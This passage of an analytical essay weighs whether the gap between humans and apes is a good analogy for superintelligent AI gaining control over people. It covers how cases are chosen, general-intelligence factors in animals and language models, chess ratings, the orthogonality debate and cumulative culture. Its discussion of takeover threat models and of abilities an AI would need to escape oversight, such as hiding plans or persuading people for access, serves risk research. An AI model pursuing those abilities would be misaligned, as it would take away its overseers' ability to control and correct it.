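The last row describes superintelligence best, but it contains no cases, so its 0.50 is just Laplace's starting assumption. People who worry about AI tend to emphasise the gap in ability, and their critics the fact that people build the system. Each side can find a row that supports its view, but no case in the table combines the two features.

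Neither 0.67 nor 0.40 is a forecast. Laplace's rule treats the cases as independent draws from the same population as the next one, but nobody drew these at random. Apes and farm animals both lost out to the rise of humans, so they are arguably one case. Merging them gives two losses in seven and an estimate of 0.33. Counting only gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans, each as a separate case, gives three losses in three and an estimate of 0.80. A superintelligence would also be too unlike the cases in the table for a forecast based on them to meet Yudkowsky's standard.

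The estimates would be imprecise even if the cases were a fair sample. With one loss in one case, the middle 90% of the probability for the loss rate lies between 0.22 and 0.97. With three losses in eight cases, it lies between 0.17 and 0.66.

### Who picks the cases

Nearly everyone who proposes a case already has a view about AI. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* looked for analogies to risks, so it found cases that ended badly. *Hunting Superintelligence* asked how something less intelligent could compete with something far more intelligent, and found a beetle that eats frogs. One speaker can offer several cases that support different conclusions. Besides the mother and the five-year-old, Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up wanting to kill its owner. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also called AI systems alien beings.

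Honest people can end up with a biased sample too, because some outcomes are more memorable. People write about conquests and usurpers far more often than about clients whose lawyers did what they asked. Suppose the weaker party lost control in 30 cases out of 100, and people remember 90% of those losses but only 10% of the other cases. They will remember 27 losses and 7 other cases, so a true rate of 30% will look like 79%. The bias can also run the other way, since peoples who lost everything often left few records. Adding more remembered cases doesn't help, because they are selected in the same way.

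An agreed rule would have to fix the choice of cases before anyone looked at the outcomes. It would need to define control, since a baby that gets fed and a client who can fire her lawyer have very different kinds of control. It would also need to define a single case, so that nobody could add weight by listing three species of ape. Each restriction would need a causal reason. Someone who admits only cases in which the weaker party made the stronger should be able to explain how making something helps to control it, and why that would still work when one party is much stronger than the other.

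How people search for cases also matters. A moderator who praised Carlier and Davidson's essay on LessWrong still wished they had described their search method, as medical reviewers do, because their main finding was that certain papers hardly exist. People looking for historical cases could publish their search method and have others fill in the columns without knowing which side each answer would help. Critics and worriers could write the rule for which cases count together.

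Even then, someone would have to fill in the column for the gap in general ability. Most people will accept "large" for humans and cows, but without a common scale it is much less clear what to write for a corporation, or for a program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else.

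## Whether species and machines can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

Many people picture a common scale of intelligence as a straight line. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws one that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to the "village idiot" and Einstein, who are almost side by side, and then continues far to the right. Bostrom used nearly the same picture in his 2015 talk. Anyone who accepts it will expect AI to take a long time to reach the village idiot, pass Einstein soon afterwards, and end up further above people than people are above chimpanzees.

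When Yudkowsky showed his line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky puts Einstein close to the village idiot because all humans, like the cars in his comparison, share essentially the same design. But a small change in a brain's design can make a large difference to what it can do. Yudkowsky fills the right-hand end of the line with planet-sized computers and minds from science fiction, and admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence.

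### What the argument needs from the line

A single scale of intelligence ranks every mind and shows how far apart they are, but the species-gap argument needs much less than that. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ngo says only that AI will overtake people at the "types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". A system could do that and still be bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. AI Impacts also raises the objection that a calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Ngo's wording avoids this objection but doesn't specify which tasks matter.

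*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes a similar point about the leading chess program. Some humans understand certain positions at least as well as Stockfish does, yet it beats every human player. Similarly, an AI could trail people in some fields and still win a struggle for control.

Whether intelligence has one scale or many affects what people can predict about an AI. If all abilities rise together, an AI that is brilliant at mathematics will probably also be good at outwitting its overseers, and they can't count on keeping an advantage in any ability. If abilities vary separately, success in mathematics is weak evidence of skill at deception or persuasion. Overseers then have to test those abilities directly, and people might stay ahead in some of them for years.

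### Ranking animals

In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised colleagues who compared fish, rats and monkeys as if they were successive stages leading to humans. Monkeys did not descend from rats, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. A ranking of living species therefore does not show how intelligence evolved. People can still rank animals by test scores, but a different test may produce a different order.

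In the best-known example, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) flashed numerals at random places on a touch screen, covered them with white squares, and had chimpanzees and university students touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, did much better than the students. However, Ayumu had practised far more, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised the task could match him.

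In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding says that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but a later result undermines that claim. Even equal working memory would be hard to reconcile with a single scale of intelligence that places the two species far apart.

Psychologists have a more systematic way to look for a common scale. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and a general factor, often called *g*, summarises this pattern in a single dimension. It typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for a similar factor in other animals.

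There is good evidence for a general factor of intelligence in mice. In a typical experiment, a few dozen mice each learn to associate a signal with danger, avoid something unpleasant, tell smells apart and find their way through two mazes. One factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the variation in their performance. Mice that score highly on this factor also do better on tests of simple reasoning, and a study of 43 mice found that differences in fear, senses or general activity did not explain the factor.

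Results for chimpanzees are less consistent. One team tested 106 chimpanzees and found two separate factors but no general one. Another team tested 99 on most of the same tasks and did find a general factor. It was partly heritable, and the results were stable when the team retested 86 of the animals two years later. Burkart and colleagues note that the outcome can depend on statistical choices, such as whether researchers sort the tasks into categories beforehand.

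Other researchers compare whole species, which is closer to what the line requires. One analysis pooled nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of non-human primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, and the great apes ranked highest. Another analysis used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher.

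Primate species seem to fall roughly along one scale in broad comparisons, but the ranking is less clear in finer ones. When researchers analysed the performance of 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks, they found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisy, and that species of similar ability differ mainly in their specialities.

Even a clear general factor need not have a single cause. If each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, scores will be positively correlated even if no single ability is used in every test. The commentary *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also raises concerns about ranking species. The causes may also differ between species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*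 mentions a proposal that other animals' scores depend more on learned associations, while people are more likely to work out rules.

### Why a factor within a species gives no scale between species

A general factor within a species describes how its members differ from their own average. In the simplest model, an individual's score on a task is

species average on that task + (loading × *g*) + noise,

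where the loading is how much the score rises with each unit of *g*. Researchers subtract the average before they look for the factor, so the result contains no information about whether one species' average is higher than another's.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Number memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, species A | 70 | 40 |
| Average score, species B | 50 | 60 |
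| Loading, in both species | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that within each of two species, an animal that is better at a memory task tends to be better at a planning task. However strong this general factor (*g*) is, species A could still be two units of *g* above species B when measured by memory scores and two units below when measured by planning scores, so no single number would describe the gap between them.

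Humans and chimpanzees fit on one scale only if the gap between them on every task equals that task's loading on *g* times the same difference in *g*. They don't seem to meet this condition. With practice, the two species are about equal at remembering numerals, but only humans learn advanced language. The condition could still hold if memory had almost nothing to do with *g*, but Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and *g* in humans. The memory comparison is weak evidence because it rests on one famous chimpanzee and a few practised humans. Still, the human lead clearly varies a great deal from task to task, even for small children, who match chimpanzees on physical problems and beat them on social ones.

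Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism more broadly in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. The general factor is a property of a population, so it doesn't show how general any individual is. AI systems have no natural population, so any general factor found among them depends on which programs someone decides to include.

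One proposal is to measure each individual separately by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. Its capability is the area under that curve. The more sharply the curve falls, the higher the individual's generality, so a perfectly general system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. On one set of letter puzzles, a particular human was more general than a particular program but less capable. On a different test, humans and simple learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general.

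This makes it possible to compare a person, an ape and a computer without pooling them into one population. But somebody has to decide how to measure the difficulty of a problem, and both capability and generality can change with that decision. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a computer, whereas people could easily recognise a friend from behind long before any computer could.

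### General factors among AI systems

Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The first factor usually explains more of the variation than it does in people or mice:

| Who took the tests | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Usually 5 or more tasks | Usually 30–40% | Burkart and colleagues |
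| Humans | Many test batteries | About 40% | Burkart and colleagues |
| 62 primate species | 5 kinds of reported behaviour | 65% | Burkart and colleagues |
| 156 language models | 10 benchmarks | 75% | *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) |
| 19 language models | 5 benchmarks | 90% | Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* |

These percentages don't show that AI has a more unified intelligence than people. A more varied sample generally produces a stronger first factor, which is one reason comparing lemurs with great apes gives a higher figure than comparing mice with one another. Language models vary enormously, and a weak model from 2023 is worse than a strong one from 2025 at practically everything. When Krakauer removed the overall improvement over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. Developers also train their models on much of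 the same text and aim at many of the same benchmarks.

Some studies have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three separable abilities. A later study found a general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then 80% over the next six months, and only 64% after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which helps more with difficult mathematics than with recalling facts. His interpretation is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from just four models. In a cumulative analysis that added models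 in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But most of this negative correlation follows from arithmetic. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the five vary by similar amounts, the average correlation must be about −1/4 whether or not models specialise. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

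None of these studies compares AI with people. If every model recalled facts better than any human and planned a dinner party worse than any human, a general factor could still explain 90% of the variation in scores across models, because it only describes how the models differ from one another. A general factor within a species can't rank two species for the same reason.

In 2026 AI systems proved famous theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. On Yudkowsky's line, a system that can do that should be well past Einstein and should find everything else a human mind can do easy. But mathematics is unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check a proof and the system can try again thousands of times. Nobody can check so quickly whether a negotiation succeeded or a plan for a hospital was wise, so progress on such tasks may well be slower. Krakauer's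 data stop in December 2025, before the biggest mathematical results of 2026, and his five main benchmarks cover only general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so they can't show how uneven the newest systems are at anything else.

A system can also be good at a task but need a lot of practice to learn it. Game-playing programs have typically needed far more practice games than a person to reach a given strength. Developers have had little reason to change this, because a program can easily practise against itself. This need for practice would matter for controlling an AI if the AI had to act in a situation it couldn't rehearse.

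### How much room there is above the best human

Vinding uses chess to test the distances on the line. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. He puts an early beginner at about 300 and a novice at about 800. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, peaked at 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. On these figures, the human range is nearly 2,600 points wide, with only about 700 points above it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky drew.

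The history of computer chess is some evidence that the range of human ability is not tiny, because computers should have crossed a tiny range quickly. They first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

The estimated ceiling of 3600 looks doubtful, though. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700. Programs mostly play one another, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's, but AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on chess performance. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* notes that a million times more processors would not make a program a million times stronger.

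Any ceiling in chess also depends partly on draws. The Elo formula says that a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If Carlsen could draw one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, he would average 0.05 points, which puts perfection only about 510 points above him. If he drew one game in a hundred, it would be about 920 points above him. Noughts and crosses is the extreme case, because a careful child can draw every game against a perfect opponent. The child has no room above them, but only because the game is so simple.

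The wide range of ratings below Carlsen is also partly due to practice, since Carlsen has trained since childhood and a beginner has hardly played. Yudkowsky's line is about what different brains could do, but the difference in ratings also reflects thousands of hours of study. Chimpanzees don't play chess, so the ratings can't show whether the gap between a chimpanzee and a beginner is larger or smaller than the gap between a beginner and Carlsen.

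The biggest problem for the species-gap argument is that a gap can be small compared with the human range and still decide almost every contest. At 718 Elo points below perfect play, Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against a perfect player. If a struggle for control resembled chess, the much larger gap between a beginner and Carlsen would be little comfort.

In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. In 2020 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down, but no program could beat him if it started with only its king. People would begin with a large advantage over a new AI system, since they own the computers and decide what the system may do. So the gap in skill isn't enough to predict who wins.

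Chess is also a poor guide to how much room for improvement there is in open-ended tasks, as Vinding partly concedes when he calls it a limited game. Chess players must work within fixed rules on a small board, but scientists and engineers can change the problem or build better tools, and their work may have no equivalent of perfect play. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 show that it was possible to improve on what the best mathematicians had achieved, though some of the improvement may come from speed and persistence rather than deeper insight.

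Yudkowsky has since accepted part of the criticism. He says he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparently matching the village idiot to apparently matching Einstein, but he hasn't withdrawn his claim about the space above Einstein. Language models learn from human writing, which takes them quickly to something like an ordinary human level, but going further has required new methods. The slow progress beyond that level may therefore reflect the time needed to develop those methods as well as the width of the human range.

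Vinding also argues that chimpanzees and humans differ in kind, because only humans understand abstract ideas. He quotes Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can use physics and economics to reason about minds much greater than their own. If so, the scale has a threshold that people have already passed, which is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be as baffling to us as we are to goldfish. But people can know the general limits on a mind without knowing what it is trying to do, just as they can know the rules of chess without knowing why Stockfish moved its bishop.

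### Two senses of "intelligence"

Even if one scale existed, people could disagree about what it measures. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe from AI depends on two different meanings of "intelligence". They set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (*This is known as the orthogonality thesis.*)
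3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

They think the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning human-like ability but more of it, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one is given. Each premise may be true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help. A being with general intelligence could think about its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, which makes the second premise doubtful. A system with only instrumental intelligence might resemble a superhuman Go program, which deals only with the board and threatens nobody. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this would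 never question whether winning is worth it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that wants only paperclips can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it will judge "better" by which goal leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the one it has. Greater intelligence wouldn't change this, because the system would still want only paperclips. Häggström admits that his reply leaves some questions open if there are objective moral truths.

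As Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that moral reasoning and knowledge limit the final goals a system can have. The ability to reconsider a goal doesn't establish that. Müller and Cannon's argument needs this claim, and they support it mainly by pointing to humans, who did not get their goals the way an AI would.

The mountain gorilla's near-extinction and recovery partly support both sides. Humans' ability to reflect on their goals didn't prevent the harm, but it may have helped reverse it. Even if a superintelligence did rethink a harmful goal, people might still be unable to oversee it.

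Häggström adds in a footnote that intelligence has many dimensions, and that increasing it means improving on at least one of them without getting worse on any other. With this definition, no one has to decide how much memory is worth how much planning, but many pairs of minds can't be ranked. If chimpanzees were better than humans at even one mental skill, neither species would rank above the other. Defining superintelligence by "nearly all cognitive tasks that matter" avoids this problem but requires deciding which tasks matter.

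### Findings that would favour one scale or many

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme statistical models that researchers can fit to benchmark scores. In one, each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. In the other, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across existing AI models, which is already strong evidence against the first extreme. These correlations don't establish the second, since later AI models could improve at everything for many separate reasons.

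A harder test would compare models of similar size and age. Researchers could use the models' scores in mathematics and programming to predict how well they do at a quite different task, such as persuading a sceptical stranger. Accurate predictions would be evidence for a single scale of intelligence, while large differences in persuasion between models that were equal at mathematics would be evidence for many scales.

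Training experiments would give better evidence about causes. In mice, practice at working memory raised the general factor, which suggests that the tasks share an underlying process. Developers could train a model on one ability and see whether unrelated ones improve. Mathematical progress would be a warning that other abilities might be growing too if training in mathematics also made the model better at spotting lies. If the training improved only mathematics, a proof of a famous theorem would be much weaker evidence about how hard the model is to control.

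To rank people and machines on one scale, researchers would also need to give both the same tasks and compare the gaps in their performance. If one scale fits both, AI should overtake people on different tasks in a regular order, and the same problems should be hard for both. If the newest systems still trailed people on some tasks that people find easy, even as their lead grew on tasks that people find hard, that would be evidence for many scales.

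People worried about control could start by studying the abilities an AI would need to escape oversight, such as hiding its plans or persuading someone to give it access, and the ability its overseers would need to catch it, even without a complete map of intelligence. Krakauer's five main benchmarks test none of these abilities.

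## Whether intelligence is what gave humans control over other species

Even if humans and apes did fit on one scale of intelligence, humans' higher place on it might not explain why they control other species. The species-gap argument works only if intelligence is a large part of the cause. If humans control other species because of something else, AI could surpass humans in intelligence without gaining similar control.

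Researchers haven't settled the question. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, compare about two dozen hypotheses about human evolution and say that no unifying explanation is widely accepted. They add that many of the hypotheses don't compete, because they answer different questions.

The simplest explanation is that larger brains make each human better than an ape at remembering, planning and inventing. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises one version, in which humans live in so many environments mainly because they can think up new solutions to problems.

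Other explanations emphasise interactions between people. Miles writes in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that the biologist John Maynard Smith listed high intelligence through language among the eight major transitions in the history of life. Miles also emphasises cooperation, since chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred and humans form nations. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace human culture to hunter-gatherers sharing camps with unrelated people and moving often from camp to camp, which gives an idea from one camp many chances to reach others.

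The explanation that matters most for AI is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves. It lets a person of ordinary ability use discoveries made by millions of other people.

These explanations can all be partly true. For example, language makes teaching easier, and cooking may have allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which made people better at learning from one another.

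### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are generally more intelligent than apes. If they are, young children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of problem. If humans instead evolved a special skill for learning from others, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on physical problems and much better on social ones.

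The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to fetch something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what an adult was trying and failing to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
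|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding hints about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |

Herrmann and colleagues consider this strong support for the special-skill hypothesis. The apes had grown up in close contact with humans, so unfamiliarity with people probably doesn't explain why they copied so badly.

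However, the averages depend heavily on two tasks. The children and chimpanzees are level on physical problems only if the stick task, which consisted of a single trial, is included. Without it, the children lead by 73% to 67%. The copying task had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's social lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still much larger than their lead on physical problems.

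Herrmann and colleagues also noticed that the children did better on every causal task except the one with the stick. They accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour. That ability would be much closer to general intelligence than a talent for social learning.

The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If the tests barely distinguish chimpanzees from monkeys or ravens, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks are weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

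The children were also far from grown up, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Testing human adults wouldn't solve this problem, because they have spent decades learning from other people, so nobody could tell how much of their lead came from their brains rather than their education.

### Evidence for cumulative culture

Some of the best evidence for the power of culture comes from traditions that work even though their followers don't know why. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped a step to save work would notice nothing wrong with the meal, so following the tradition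 is safer than trusting one's own judgment.

*The cultural evolution of technology*, by Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, describes the Central Inuit, who lived in small groups where winter temperatures averaged about −25°C. They survived with tailored caribou-skin clothing, snow houses that stayed at about 10°C inside, and soapstone lamps that burned seal fat, because there was no wood. One person probably could not have invented all of this in time to survive the cold.

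Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* has more cases, and a commenter summarises some of them in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably. Some isolated groups lost the ability to make boats and other complex technology after their populations fell below a certain size. Their brains presumably hadn't changed, so a fall in intelligence probably doesn't explain the loss. But they might have run out of suitable materials or stopped needing boats.

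AI Impacts makes the same argument with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average modern American, can order drinks from across the ocean. Almost all of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many other people over many generations.

These examples all compare humans with other humans, so they show that knowledge makes an enormous difference between people of roughly similar intelligence, but not what a very large difference in intelligence would do. A chimpanzee with an Inuit toolkit and a patient teacher would not learn to sew a caribou coat. So culture may explain why modern people are more powerful than ancient ones, while differences between brains explain why humans have so much more culture than chimpanzees.

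### Modern brains long before modern power

*Homo sapiens* appeared at least 200,000 years ago with a brain about as large as ours, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Early humans had nothing like the control over other species that people have today. Still, they cooked their food, and hunter-gatherers reached every continent except Antarctica and probably helped to wipe out many large mammals. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter in the forum thread, therefore goes too far when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

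Ben-Dor and Barkai report that brain volume roughly doubled between the earliest members of our genus and late *Homo sapiens*, but has fallen since the end of the last ice age. Human power therefore grew fastest while brains were getting slightly smaller. Each explanation has to account for this delay:

| Explanation | Why control came so long after modern-sized brains |
|---|---|
| Larger individual brains | Capable people needed time and larger populations to use their abilities, or brains improved in ways that skulls don't record |
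| Language | Complex language appeared late, or was much more useful once people could write |
| Cooperation | Very large groups became possible only with farming and cities |
| Cumulative culture | Knowledge grows slowly at first because people have little to build on |

Cumulative culture is the most natural explanation for the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that human know-how doubled every 10,000 years. In 200,000 years it would double 20 times, growing about a millionfold, and half of the total would come from the last 10,000 years. But the same explanation would also have fitted a delay of 50,000 or 500,000 years, so its fit with the actual delay is only weak evidence for it.

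Cumulative culture also doesn't explain why chimpanzees, which do teach one another a few things, never built up much knowledge. Richard Ngo suggests one possible reason in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), citing work on how accurately learners copy. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) people before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles that average from 10 people to 20. A small improvement in individual brains could therefore have led to much more culture. A commenter objected that the calculation covers only one skill and doesn't show that the number of skills people can pass on would also jump.

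### Elephants, beetles and the threshold reply

If intelligence brings control, more intelligent animals should generally dominate less intelligent ones, but they don't seem to. Elephants don't control beetles, moths or gnats (the three examples AI Impacts has used), though they are much more intelligent. These examples are a weak test, because elephants and insects rarely compete. In a better example from the forum thread, chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which kill them fairly often.

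The usual reply is that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. People in the thread suggest several possible thresholds, such as making weapons that are better than other animals' teeth and claws, or accumulating knowledge over many generations. Below the threshold, a larger brain uses a lot of energy and brings little power.

This reply is plausible, but it weakens the species-gap argument. Humans are the only species known to have crossed such a threshold, and people proposed it already knowing that humans had gained control over other species, so the human case can't also be strong evidence for it. The comparison with apes also involves one species above the threshold and one below it, whereas humans and superintelligent AI would both be above it. AI would dominate only if there were another threshold further up, or if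 a large enough difference above the first one were also decisive, and as one commenter wrote, nobody knows where the next threshold is.

### Vinding's zero-to-one step

Vinding argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly because of two steps that can happen only once. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express physics and biology, and from having no cumulative technology to systematically reshaping the world. He argues that AI might make human theories more accurate or harvest more energy than people do, but it can't repeat either step. He adds that both steps also separate early humans from modern ones, and took thousands of years of cultural change. He therefore thinks the comparison with chimpanzees makes people overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly far surpass everyone else.

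One good reply is that whether a change goes from zero to one depends on how someone describes it. Chimpanzees pass on some techniques, so they aren't quite at zero, and AI systems can do things that no human can, such as making an exact copy of a trained mind within minutes. Another good reply is that a difference in degree can also be decisive. One commenter in the thread imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lived normally. A person in that position would probably feel overwhelmed after a few waking days, even though the other people would be no more intelligent than before and only 30 times as fast.

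Vinding's argument is therefore stronger on how suddenly AI might pull ahead than on whether people will ultimately keep control. He says himself that it is no reason for complacency.

### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano made a different argument against using human evolution as a guide to AI. In a 2018 essay that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, he says that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, do science or accumulate culture, so it isn't surprising if a few simple changes suddenly made their descendants much better at these things. But AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more smoothly. If so, people would have experience with weaker systems before facing very powerful ones.

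Replying to Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness, but thought Christiano had missed what evolution's success shows. Natural selection favoured humans who were good at making handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Only a modest number of genetic changes separate humans from their ape-like ancestors. Yudkowsky infers that small changes to a mind's design can greatly increase the range of things it can do, and that AI developers might come across such a change too. He noted that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of humans' impact on the world.

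Ngo also raises the possibility that developers may make mistakes like evolution's. The field of AI dismissed neural networks for years, though they later proved extremely useful. Developers may also train AI systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow. Ngo puts the chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement at only 30%.

In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered with the example of a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a project and learns it very quickly. The student seems to make a sudden leap, but had never tried to learn algebra before. Shah's point is that even developers who are bad at improving AI will select for usefulness, which evolution never did.

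Christiano's argument fits AI progress up to 2026 fairly well, since companies have sold useful systems for years, though those systems still fail at some things people find easy. The sudden jump Yudkowsky expects could still come later. But they disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and how much warning people will get. Christiano never claims that people would keep control of much more capable systems, and Ngo points out that even the gradual change Christiano expects would be much faster than mainstream forecasts predict.

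### Applying the cultural explanation to AI

The cultural explanation seems to support people who doubt the species-gap argument. If individual intelligence isn't what gave humans control, a more intelligent machine might not gain control either. AI Impacts gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, worked on it. By this reasoning, we shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat cleverer than one person to out-invent a whole society.

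However, AI systems may have more of the advantages that the cultural explanation credits. They learn from far more text than any person could read. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. Digital copying also makes *p* in Ngo's formula almost exactly 1, so skills need never die out. To show how much AI depends on inherited human knowledge, a commenter in the forum thread pointed out that someone in 1950 with the code and computing power to train a modern language model might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

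AI systems could also work in very large teams. Suppose a company set 10,000 copies of one system to work on a problem for 100 hours. Together they would put in a million hours, as many as a person working 2,000 hours a year would put in over 500 years. Each copy would also start with knowledge that took humans centuries to accumulate.

However, AI Impacts notes that some problems are too hard for any human, so adding more people doesn't help. The first AI that can solve such a problem surpasses all of humanity, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

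The cultural explanation therefore weakens the premise that humans dominate because individual humans are more intelligent, but it does little to weaken the conclusion that AI could gain control over humans. If humans gained control through accumulated knowledge and cooperation, AI could do so by being better at both. The comparison with apes would still be evidence for that outcome, but the shared mechanism would be knowledge and cooperation rather than individual intelligence.

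Apes had no share in human culture, but people have the advantage of being able to read what AI systems discover and use AI tools themselves. AI Impacts also points out that what someone can do with society's knowledge depends on having a job, money and legal rights, and people may not give AI systems any of these. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes an agent's intelligence and knowledge from the actions it is able and permitted to take. A system that knows a great deal but can't act or communicate has almost no effect on the world. But this protection will shrink if companies give AI systems more access to make them more useful.

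AI Impacts sees no reason to expect moderately superhuman systems to build up a private stock of knowledge, since most households sell their work instead of trying to create a rival economy. This is less reassuring about superintelligence, which might not need to trade with anyone.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could follow the same children and apes for several years. If the children pulled ahead on physical problems nobody had taught them about, that would support the explanation based on larger individual brains. If they pulled ahead mainly on things adults had taught them, that would support the explanation based on culture.

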